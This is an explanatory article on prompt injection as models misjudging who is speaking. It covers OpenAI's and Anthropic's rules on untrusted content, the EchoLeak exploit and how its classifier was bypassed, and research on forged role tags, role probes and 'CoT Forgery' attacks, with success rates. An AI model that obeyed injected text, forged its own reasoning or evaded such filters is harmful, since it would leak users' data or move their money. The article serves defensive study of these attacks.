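# Prompt injection as mistaken principal attribution: how language models misjudge who is speaking

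## Who may instruct a language model, and how other people's text reaches it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows instructions in it that the attacker had no authority to give. The attack became more dangerous when companies began to deploy agents, which read web pages, mail and files on somebody's behalf and can also send messages, run code or move money. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, argued at a trade conference that a successful injection once produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. Fogel, whose talk was covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), regards the problem as architectural and still unsolved.

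In law and economics, a principal is the party for whom an agent acts. A language model has several: the developer that trained it, the operator that deploys it in a product, and the user who types requests. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" to mean the operator.) Everyone else whose words reach the model is a non-principal, and their words are untrusted content. Most web pages and emails are harmless, but they are still untrusted because their authors have no authority to instruct the model. Principal attribution is judging which principal, if any, a piece of text represents.

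Suppose a user asks an email agent to pay the Acme invoice in the inbox. The agent opens a message from Acme, a supplier, that gives an amount, a due date and an account number. The message also asks for the user's bank statements to be sent to an outside address. No principal made that request. It may have come from an Acme clerk or from someone who broke into Acme's mail system, but neither has any authority over the agent. The agent can't simply disregard the email, because it needs the account number to make the payment. It must use the account number and ignore the request, even though both come from the same untrusted author.

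### One sequence of tokens

A clerk doing this job on paper would hear the instruction from a manager and take the invoice out of an envelope, so the two would be hard to confuse. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) assembled by software. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, describe what this looks like in practice. When the agent chooses its next step, the sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning about where to look, the search command it issued and the full text of the email, joined end to end. A retrieved web page can be enormous, and an injected line may occupy only a few tokens in the middle of it.

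Apart from what training fixed in its weights, the model has only the sequence to work from. If software deletes an exchange from the sequence, the model has no record of it, and if software rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model continues from the rewritten version.

The software divides the sequence into roles: system, user, assistant (the model's visible output), reasoning and tool. A pair of markers, called a role tag, encloses each stretch of text. The software arranges the tags and text in a fixed pattern for each model, called the chat template. The markers are usually special tokens, which are reserved symbols that only the software can insert. If someone types the same characters into a message, they become ordinary tokens. For example, Ye and colleagues note that a reasoning tag typed into Claude, Anthropic's model, might arrive as several separate tokens instead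 of the real marker. So if the software does this conversion properly, the sender of the Acme email can't close the tool role and open a user role by typing out the tags.

Nobody designed role tags as a security boundary. In 2020, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with another question. People found that they could get answers by typing speaker labels, as in a script, because the training data contained plenty of dialogue. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced those typed labels with tags that software inserts and users can't edit. The tool role was introduced to return the results of simple function calls, but it came to carry everything an agent receives from outside. The reasoning role gave models somewhere to work before answering. Each addition solved an immediate engineering problem, and Ye and colleagues observe that the same few tags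 now have to convey authority, possible hostility, the model's own identity and the kind of text it should produce next.

Even a correctly placed tag identifies only the channel a message came through, and that channel can carry more than one person's words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, uses the user role both for what end users type and as a "catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to receive. It also notes that businesses using OpenAI's programming interface may submit assistant messages that the model never produced.

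### The developers' written rules

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which only the document itself can contain, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message have no authority.

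The procedure built on these levels has two stages. The model should first collect candidate instructions from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It should then discard candidates that conflict with something higher, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. Text in quotation marks or in a structured data format, attachments, images and tool results supply no candidates unless a principal delegates authority to them. The line about bank statements in the Acme email is therefore not a candidate, so the model never has to compare its rank with that of the user's request. The user's silence about bank statements would not give the line authority either. The agent may still report the line as information about what the email contains.

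The rule is clear when the tags and quotation marks are right, but OpenAI concedes in the same document that they often won't be. In one of its examples, a user pastes a list of productivity tips and asks for help with an email to colleagues. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mail for sensitive numbers and forward them to a stranger. All of this is correctly labelled as user text because the user sent it, but the label doesn't show who wrote it. The model should draft the email, point out the stray request and ask whether the user meant it. More generally, it should do its best to infer where unmarked outside text begins and ends, and treat that text as if it were in quotation marks. OpenAI warns operators that if they insert outside text without any formatting, the model may find it "extremely difficult" to tell an injected instruction from a genuine one.

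OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition is organised around five values, with fidelity to human intent as the foundation, and that its change log lists an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ordering of authority. That update seems to have been modest, since thezvi's comparison of the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The list of risks did change. The 2025 text mentioned malicious instructions on a website as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal, while the new text makes manipulation by third parties a separate category.

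The revision also contains an example very similar to the Acme case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop over the bank details. An account number contains no instruction, yet whoever controls it controls where the money goes. An Acme email with a false account number and no extra line could therefore send the user's money to a thief without containing any instruction for the model to disregard.

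Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes much the same position in different terms. It names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's principals. Claude should treat instructions from any other source, including other people, other AI systems, documents, search results and tool outputs, as information to weigh and not as directives. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should take into account that the email contains them and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

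The two companies therefore agree about the Acme line, and it's hard to find anyone who defends the opposite rule. But a written rule doesn't affect a model's behavior until the model is trained to follow it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that OpenAI trains on such a ranking, with system first, then developer, user and tool. But OpenAI acknowledged, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document.

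### From a translation prank to EchoLeak

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 abandoned its assigned task, such as translating a passage, because the passage contained a conflicting instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the examples in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In these early cases, the person supplying the hostile text was usually the user, and any victim was the company whose product no longer worked as intended.

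Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, described what they called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an application later retrieves by itself. The attacker needs no access to the product and no contact with the user, who becomes the victim. The researchers tried this on Bing's chat feature and on applications they had built around OpenAI's models. Their demonstrations included stealing personal information, distorting summaries of search results, and injecting an email that got an assistant to send the same text to other recipients. In direct prompt injection, a user, who is a principal, oversteps by overriding the operator. In the indirect form, the attacker isn't a principal of any rank, which ought to make the model's decision easier.

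Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by pulling relevant passages from their mail, files and chats into the model's input. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. In Aim Labs' account, an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email touches, the retrieval software places the email in the same input as confidential company material. The instructions direct the model to write some of that material into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sends the material to the attacker when it tries to load the image. The employee does not have to click on anything or open the email.

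Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI system. The classifier checked for text aimed at a machine, but the model also acted on text ostensibly aimed at a person. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported no affected customers. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, not a known theft, but it targeted a widely used product and had to defeat several ordinary web protections as well as the model.

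### The confused deputy, and the remedy that databases had

Computer security calls this kind of accident a confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to alter that file, even though the user did not.

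The compiler held authority from one party and used it at the request of another, without anyone breaking an access control. Nothing in the request indicated whose authority should apply. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler would try to open the debugging file with the user's rights and fail. The Acme agent is a deputy in the same sense. The sender of the email can't read the user's bank statements but the agent can, and the sender is trying to use that access by adding the extra line. Checks on what the agent may do help only to a limited extent, because its job is to read and send mail. Fogel made a similar point about lists of pre-approved commands. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these lists made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on them.

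The comparison is limited because Hardy's compiler could mechanically identify the file name as part of the user's command from the slot it arrived in. The compiler lacked a way to connect that fact to a permission. A language model has to work out where the text came from before the question of permission arises.

SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, looks like a better guide, because the industry found a fix for it that works. SQL is a language for querying databases. An unsafe program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a surname, into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the surname early, and the database then executes the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by first sending the database the command with an empty slot for the surname. The program then sends the surname separately.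 Whatever the visitor types can only fill the slot, because the database has already parsed the command.

Role tags only partly separate instructions from data in a language model. Special tokens stop an outsider from forging the boundary between roles, much as escaping quotation marks stops an apostrophe in a surname from ending a database string early. But a database also has a parser that fixes which parts of a query are commands and which are values, and a language model has no such stage. The tokens of the user's request and those of the email pass through the same layers, and any of them can influence what the model writes next. The role tag is also a token, and the model learns from examples how it affects the text it encloses. A model that has to find the account number in the email must process the email as language, so the email can't be kept out of its interpretation altogether.

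The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It was concerned that security teams who accept the analogy will expect the same kind of fix. The Centre argues that a model has no inherent line between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was. It recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and designing the surrounding system to limit the damage. The Centre's argument about a complete fix concerns the model alone, and leaves open how much of the separation between data and instructions a system could recover by putting a separate channel outside the model, or by keeping the model that plans the work from ever seeing the email.

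### Misreading the source, or disregarding it

Suppose the agent pays Acme and then forwards the bank statements. The model may have internally classed the extra line as the user's words, in which case it responded as it should to a user. Or it may have correctly classed the line as part of a tool result and acted on it anyway.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that the root cause is misperception, which they call role confusion. They also point out that behaviour alone can't establish this. Other researchers have moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged, but one would expect that result whether models fail to register the role or register it and ignore the ranking.

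The two failures need different remedies. If the model misreads the source, clearer marks of origin should help, but stating the rule more emphatically should do little, because the model is already applying the rule and is only wrong about the source. If it recognizes the source and complies anyway, better labels add nothing, and the fault lies in how training taught the model to respond to them.

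Good behaviour is also ambiguous. An agent that pays the invoice but ignores the extra line asking for bank statements may have recognised that the line came from an email, or it may have matched the request to a kind of attack that was common in its training data. Ye and colleagues call these role perception and attack memorisation, a distinction they borrow from Wang and colleagues. One way to tell them apart is to change the request to something dull, such as last week's meeting notes, which the sender of the email has no more right to than the bank statements. An agent that relies on the source will still decline to send them, but one that relies on familiar patterns may well comply, because the request doesn't resemble an attack. A high score on a fixed set of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model attributes text correctly.

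The two failures can also occur together. A model's internal estimate of a line's role can be a matter of degree, so a model that is a little too ready to help might follow a line that it represents as mostly email and slightly user. Separating the two failures requires experiments that hold the request fixed and vary only the signs of who sent it, or measurements inside the network before it starts to reply.

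## The cues models use to decide who sent a message

If software has assembled the sequence properly, the role of a piece of text is easy to find. In a typical chat template, each message opens with a special token, followed by an ordinary word naming the role, such as "user" or "tool". A model only has to go back to the most recent opening token and read the word after it. The word "user" can also appear in an email, but it has no special token before it there, and the sender can't type one.

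This procedure gives the answer "tool" for every word of the Acme email, however the sender phrased it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current models behave as though they follow this procedure, and misled every model it tested.

### A rule that fits in two layers

The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the failure. Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence in layers. Within a layer, an attention head lets each position gather information from earlier positions and draw on some more than others. Edelman and colleagues worked out by hand the weights for a transformer that tracks roles correctly with only two layers and one head in each.

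In the first layer, every token looks at the token just before it and records whether that was an opening token. In the second layer, the position where the model is about to write looks back for a role word that carries such a record. It gives each earlier position $j$ a score, and nearly all of its attention goes to the highest one:

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

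Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token at position $j$ is the word "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The term $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if a genuine opening token comes just before position $j$, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is close to 1 if a typed imitation does. The term $\kappa j$ favours later positions, but $\beta$ is so large that recency only breaks ties. The setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much an imitation counts.

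Suppose the Acme email contains a typed imitation of an opening token, followed by the word "user". The genuine header in front of the email scores about $2\beta$. If $\eta$ is 0, the typed word scores only $\beta$, so the network identifies the role as "tool". If $\eta$ is 1, the typed word also scores $2\beta$. The tie goes to the later word, so the network identifies the role as "user". Edelman and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting, the network with $\eta$ at 0 identifies the correct role in any conversation up to a fixed length, whatever the messages contain.

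Ordinary conversations contain no imitation tokens, so the last term is 0 everywhere and $\eta$ has no effect on what the network computes. A network that trusts imitations makes the same predictions on this data as one that ignores them, so training on it can't favour the safe network. Edelman and colleagues' construction shows that the correct rule is simple enough for a language model to learn, but they don't claim that real models contain this circuit or that training would arrive at these weights.

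### Other rules that work on ordinary conversations

A model could also usually guess a message's role from its wording, without looking at the tags, because users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data. Edelman and colleagues call this a content-based cue, as opposed to structure-based cues, which are the tokens surrounding a message. The correct procedure relies on structure, but so does a flawed one that accepts anything resembling the start of a message.

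Position is another cue, because system messages normally come first. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, and the user message was text that the model could take either as material for the task or as a new instruction. After training, the model resisted far more attacks than before, but its replies barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

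Adding swapped examples to the training data helped. Wang and colleagues then placed a few generic sentences, such as reminders to be truthful, before the main instruction in the system message. On one test, the model's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Empty filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that the network receives with the tokens. The model had been treating the text nearest the start as the privileged instruction, and the generic sentences had pushed the main instruction out of that position.

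Attackers can exploit structural cues too. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared injected instructions in plain text with instructions formatted to imitate a model's own chat template. The imitation raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated tools, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. Imitations of one model's template also worked against other models, including commercial ones whose templates are secret. Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between roles, showed some of the smallest increases in attack success. Chang and colleagues suspect that conspicuous role markers give forged messages more authority, but one model is weak evidence for that.

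If the software turns the characters an attacker types into real special tokens, the attacker has forged the tag itself, and even a model that follows the correct procedure will misidentify the sender. Edelman and colleagues note that Zhan and colleagues, working with four open models, found the attack less effective without true special tokens. In Edelman and colleagues' own experiments, the imitations always remained ordinary text, so the model had everything it needed to identify the sender.

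### Asking a model who said what

Edelman and colleagues devised a test called "Who Said What" to separate content from structure. They load a conversation into the model's input and choose a short snippet that occurs in it only once. In the user's role, they ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". The model has no task to perform and nothing to refuse, so a wrong answer can't come from a willingness to help.

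To test misleading content, the researchers took real conversations between users, assistants and tools and merged several consecutive messages into one. A user's request could then appear in the middle of a tool result, with only its wording to suggest that it came from a user. To test misleading structure, they filled every message with random web text, so that wording gave no clue to the sender, and put typed imitations of role tags around part of a message. They tried several styles of imitation on each model and kept the most effective, so those results are closer to a worst case than to an average.

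Misleading content rarely fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by contrast, made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation tags alone. The clearest figures are for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B on conversations from the researchers' own agent tasks. It identified the sender correctly in 100% of the unaltered conversations and in 0% of those with either misleading content or imitation tags. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means that the model followed the misleading cue every time.

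Edelman and colleagues found that the scores seemed sensitive to the question's exact wording, and they caution against concluding that models trade one cue off against the other. The same model may also rely on different cues in different settings.

A model's answer about who sent a message can differ from whatever guides its actions, which is one reason to measure role inference with role probes instead of questions. In a further check on Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, the models misattributed part of a tool result exactly when it contained an injection that had fooled them, which supports the view that these attacks work through misattribution. But when the researchers added a line to the injection telling the model how to answer questions about sources, Gemma answered correctly nearly every time and Qwen did in 75% of cases.

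### Comparing an injected request with a real one

An agent that ignores an injected request may have recognised that it came from a tool, or it may have refused something it would also refuse its user. Edelman and colleagues separated these two explanations using AgentDojo's "workspace" tasks. For each model, they drew over a hundred random pairs of one user task and one attacker task. In the control runs, the user asked for the user task and, once the agent had finished, asked for the attacker task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the user task, and the attacker task arrived inside a tool result that imitated a later message from the user.

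Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% of the attacker's tasks when the real user asked for them. When an injection imitating the user asked for the same tasks, the model carried out 22.0%, or about 63% as many. The 22.0% rate alone understates how well the imitation worked, because the model often did not carry out these tasks even for the real user. This is partly because some of them are plainly suspicious, such as sending a security code to a stranger and then deleting the evidence.

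| Model | Real user asks | Same request injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Edelman and colleagues think it unlikely that Claude Opus 5 obeys forged users more readily than real ones, despite its ratio of 103.6%, and 100% is within the margin of error. The ratio is also a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table, but Gemini 3 Pro carried out more than twice as many injected tasks, because it was more willing to do them no matter who asked. The ratio is the better measure of attribution, because caution about harmful requests lowers both rates.

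All these figures assume, in the attacker's favor, that the attacker's text reached the model exactly as written, with no software filtering it or escaping it (replacing characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with harmless codes). AgentDojo normally returns tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes text, so the table isn't comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. Edelman and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the attacker still couldn't insert a special token, and that a model using the correct procedure would have done no worse without filtering or escaping.

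They also ran stricter tests on two of the models. With the usual YAML format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but their attack did not succeed against Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping helped somewhat, but for Opus 5 the choice between two common data formats mattered a great deal. It's hard to see why the format would matter to a model that was reading the genuine tags.

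In a second set of agent tasks, Edelman and colleagues nearly removed harm as a factor by drawing the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool. Claude Opus 5 wrote the 24 tasks, which involved bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Imitating the user succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and in more than 98% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate was lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, although its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%. Opus 4.8 showed some resistance on AgentDojo but none here. A model's resistance in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

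### Position, role and label without an impostor

Edelman and colleagues always had an attacker imitate somebody. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examines cases where instructions from different sources simply disagree. An operator's policy usually comes first in the sequence, in the system role, and its wording often labels it as policy. If a model ignores the policy, its position, role or wording could be responsible. The paper's benchmark, WhoWins, therefore keeps the text of each instruction fixed and varies its position, role and label separately.

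WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, five instructions each ask for data field names in a different style of capitalisation. A program can tell from the reply which instruction the model followed, so no other model has to judge it. The instructions come from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. Laddha and colleagues collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran the Qwen models both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are shares of the replies that followed exactly one of the competing sources.

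One experiment gave models a line from the user and a saved note that conflicted with it, both in the user role. When the two shared one message, models followed the first line between 72.4% and 94.7% of the time, depending on the model. When each had its own message, that range fell to between 23.0% and 62.7%. Only the boundary between messages differed between the two cases. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from one that separates them.

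More surprisingly, an operator policy placed first, in the system message, won only 6.1% to 17.4% of its conflicts with later lines on Qwen 3, and 11.7% to 41.5% on Qwen 3.5. On the two gpt-oss models, where the policy was in the equivalent developer message, it won 62.9% and 75.7%. These figures slightly overstate the policy's success, because the models often replied with a question instead of acting. If those replies count as losses for the policy, its share falls to 34.6% on the smaller model and 51.0% on the larger.

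Laddha and colleagues then moved the same policy, with its label, from the system message to a user message, which still came first. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won more often as labelled user text than in the real system message for every model, by between 6.4 and 48.8 percentage points. The label "operator policy" seemed to influence the models more than the operator's actual role did.

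The placement of tool descriptions may explain part of this. The chat templates of all three families write these descriptions into the system or developer message. A policy in that message therefore sits beside them, while a policy in a user message comes after them, so moving the policy changed both its role and its position relative to the tool descriptions. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which had no task tools. The real role also clearly had some effect on gpt-oss. When the policy came last, it won about 88% of the time in the developer message, against 54% to 63% as labelled user text.

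The results suggest that placing a policy in the system message doesn't automatically protect it. Moving the policy to the end raised its share by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3, but the same preference for later text also helps an injection that comes late. The policy's share on gpt-oss dropped by 15 to 30 points when Laddha and colleagues embedded some of the instructions in longer, realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words.

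Users can't rely on the agent to mention such conflicts. When two sources conflicted, no model flagged or hedged in more than 2.92% of the replies in which it chose a side, and for some models the share was below 0.3%. Laddha and colleagues searched the answers for fixed keywords and didn't read the written reasoning, so they will have missed some unusual phrasings. Even so, the models fell far short of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which a model should point out a stray request in pasted text and ask the user about it.

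### Differences between model families

Edelman and colleagues measured who a model thinks is speaking when someone forges the cues, while Laddha and colleagues measured whose instruction it follows when the cues are genuine. Neither study found an order of cues that holds for all models. Gemini 3.6 Flash is more vulnerable to false structure, and GPT-5.4 to false content. Qwen 3 tends to follow the later message, gpt-oss tends to follow the developer's, and Qwen 3.5 falls in between. An experiment on one model family is therefore weak evidence about another, and a defence that removes one cue may protect some models well and others hardly at all.

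It's less clear why the models differ. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its ranking of roles, which fits the model's behaviour in WhoWins. But gpt-oss also has a different chat format from Qwen, and Laddha and colleagues used partly different software to run the two families. They warn that their comparison doesn't isolate a cause. The company that made a model isn't a reliable guide to its behaviour either, since the AgentDojo ratios for Anthropic's models range from 63.1% to 103.6%.

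Qwen3.5-27B, which appears in both studies, seems to follow some tool text even when it can identify the source, rather than because it misreads the source. In "Who Said What", it named the sender correctly in every unaltered conversation. In WhoWins, when a line from the user conflicted with a line in a tool result, it followed the tool result 24% of the time without written reasoning and 34% of the time with it.

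That conclusion would be premature, however, because the tool results in WhoWins consist of a label and a short command, and users typically write short commands. In Edelman and colleagues' test, the same model erred every time the content pointed to the wrong sender. In WhoWins, it may have mistaken the command in the tool result for the user's words, in which case it did misread who was speaking.

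### The cues in the Acme email

In the Acme case, the genuine tag is correct, but the sender controls everything else about the extra line. A line that reads like part of a supplier's letter suggests an outside author. If the sender instead words it the way a user would address an assistant, a model that relies on content is more likely to attribute it to the user. The sender can also type imitation role tags, which add a false structural cue if the mail tool passes the characters through unescaped.

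Position also favours the sender to some extent. The agent reads the extra line in the email after the user's request to pay the invoice, and most of the Qwen models tended to follow the later of two conflicting messages. Whether putting the line at the top of the email would help is uncertain, because Laddha and colleagues measured the advantage of the first line in user and system messages, not inside tool results.

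The win rates in WhoWins don't carry over directly, because its instructions exclude one another, while an agent can both pay the invoice and forward the bank statements. The control runs are a closer comparison, since each gave the model a single instruction with nothing opposing it. Models followed an instruction more often when it came from the user than when it appeared in a tool result, but the gap ranged from 25 percentage points to less than 0.1, so some models followed the two almost equally often. Those instructions were harmless and relevant to the task. A request for bank statements might make a model more careful, though a request for last week's meeting notes probably wouldn't.

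## What probes show about how models represent the speaker

An agent's actions and answers don't reliably show which role it gave to a line of text. Ye and colleagues instead examined the model's internal state while it read, in work on role confusion presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. By the middle layers, a token's activations reflect the preceding text as well as the token itself, so they may contain information about who wrote the token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover one such piece of information from the activations. A role probe estimates which role the model has assigned to a token.

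### Training a probe on tags alone

Real conversations are flawed training data for a role probe, even though the software records the role of every token, because tags and style are correlated. User text sits inside user tags and also tends to read like a question or a request, while reasoning sits inside reasoning tags and reads like analysis. A probe could do very well on such data by detecting questions. It would then label a question in an email as user text, regardless of how the model represented it.

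Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages from large collections of web pages and similar material and made five copies of each, placing each copy inside a different role's tags: system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. The five copies of a passage, such as an advertisement for a barbecue class, differ only in their tags, so any consistent difference between the five sets of activations must come from the tags.

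Chat templates complicate this slightly, because the assistant's visible reply comes after its reasoning and so sits later in the sequence. To stop the probe from using position as a clue, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning section and a matching amount in front of the other copies. They then discarded the activations of the tags themselves and fitted a linear classifier to the rest. For a token with activations $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

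$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. The five probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role (the reasoning score) "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability for the user role (the user score) "Userness". Most of the published figures come from a middle layer.

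### One conversation under three sets of tags

The main demonstration uses an ordinary chat about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe's reasoning score averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The probe was not trained on conversations, so this tested whether it worked on them.

Ye and colleagues next deleted every tag. The reasoning text still scored 83% as reasoning, although a probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have had nothing to detect. Finally, they put the whole chat inside one pair of user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

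When text has a recognisable style, tags have almost no effect on the probe's output, even though the probe was trained only on tags. On neutral text, the tag is the only clue to the role, and its effect is clear enough for a probe to learn. But a recognisable style appears to push the activations in the same direction as the matching tag would, and much further.

The same thing happened when user text arrived in the tool role, as it does for the Acme agent. The researchers took 200 real conversations, had each model write its own replies, and compared the user's text in user tags with the same text in tool tags.

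| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Moving the text into the tool role lowered its user score by only 3 to 12 points. Text in the assistant's style was at least as hard to relabel, and kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags.

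These figures probably overstate what a single injected line can do. The whole conversation was placed inside the tool tags, so the user's text was still visibly part of an exchange between two speakers. A line in an email lacks that context. When Ye and colleagues measured commands hidden in web pages across 100 attacks on an agent, the commands averaged a user score of 51.1% and a tool score of 32.5%. That user score is still too high for text written by a stranger, but the two scores together suggest that the model only partly represented the commands as the user's.

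Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because a linear probe measures how far a token's activations lie along one direction, and two distinct features can overlap along it, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

### Position and the system role

Models represent text as system text based on its position, whereas they rely on style for other roles. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

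This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model treated the text nearest the start as privileged. It may also explain why system prompts have less influence as they get longer, since the model would no longer recognize the later parts as system text. Ye and colleagues also tested 160 prompts in which a system instruction and a user instruction conflicted. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

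However, the tag must matter more to gpt-oss-20b than it appears to from the probe. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models pairs of formatting and style instructions that contradicted each other. gpt-oss-20b followed an instruction 20 percentage points more often when it was in the system message and the conflicting one was in the user message than when both were in a single user message. Laddha and colleagues also found that the real developer role clearly affected gpt-oss. The activations must therefore contain some information about the tag, even if the system score barely reflects it. Ye and colleagues ran the position test on only one model and expect system prompts to work differently in others.

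### Forged reasoning

A model relies on its earlier conclusions without rechecking them, because reasoning would be of little use if the model had to recheck each one. Text that passes for the model's own reasoning therefore influences it more than text that passes for the user's. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. For each forbidden request, they had a second model write a short passage in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that the request was allowed, and they placed this passage beside the request.

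The forgery was tested on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without it, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. When agents summarised web pages containing the forgery, they sent out a secrets file 56% to 70% of the time. An injected command without the forgery succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time.

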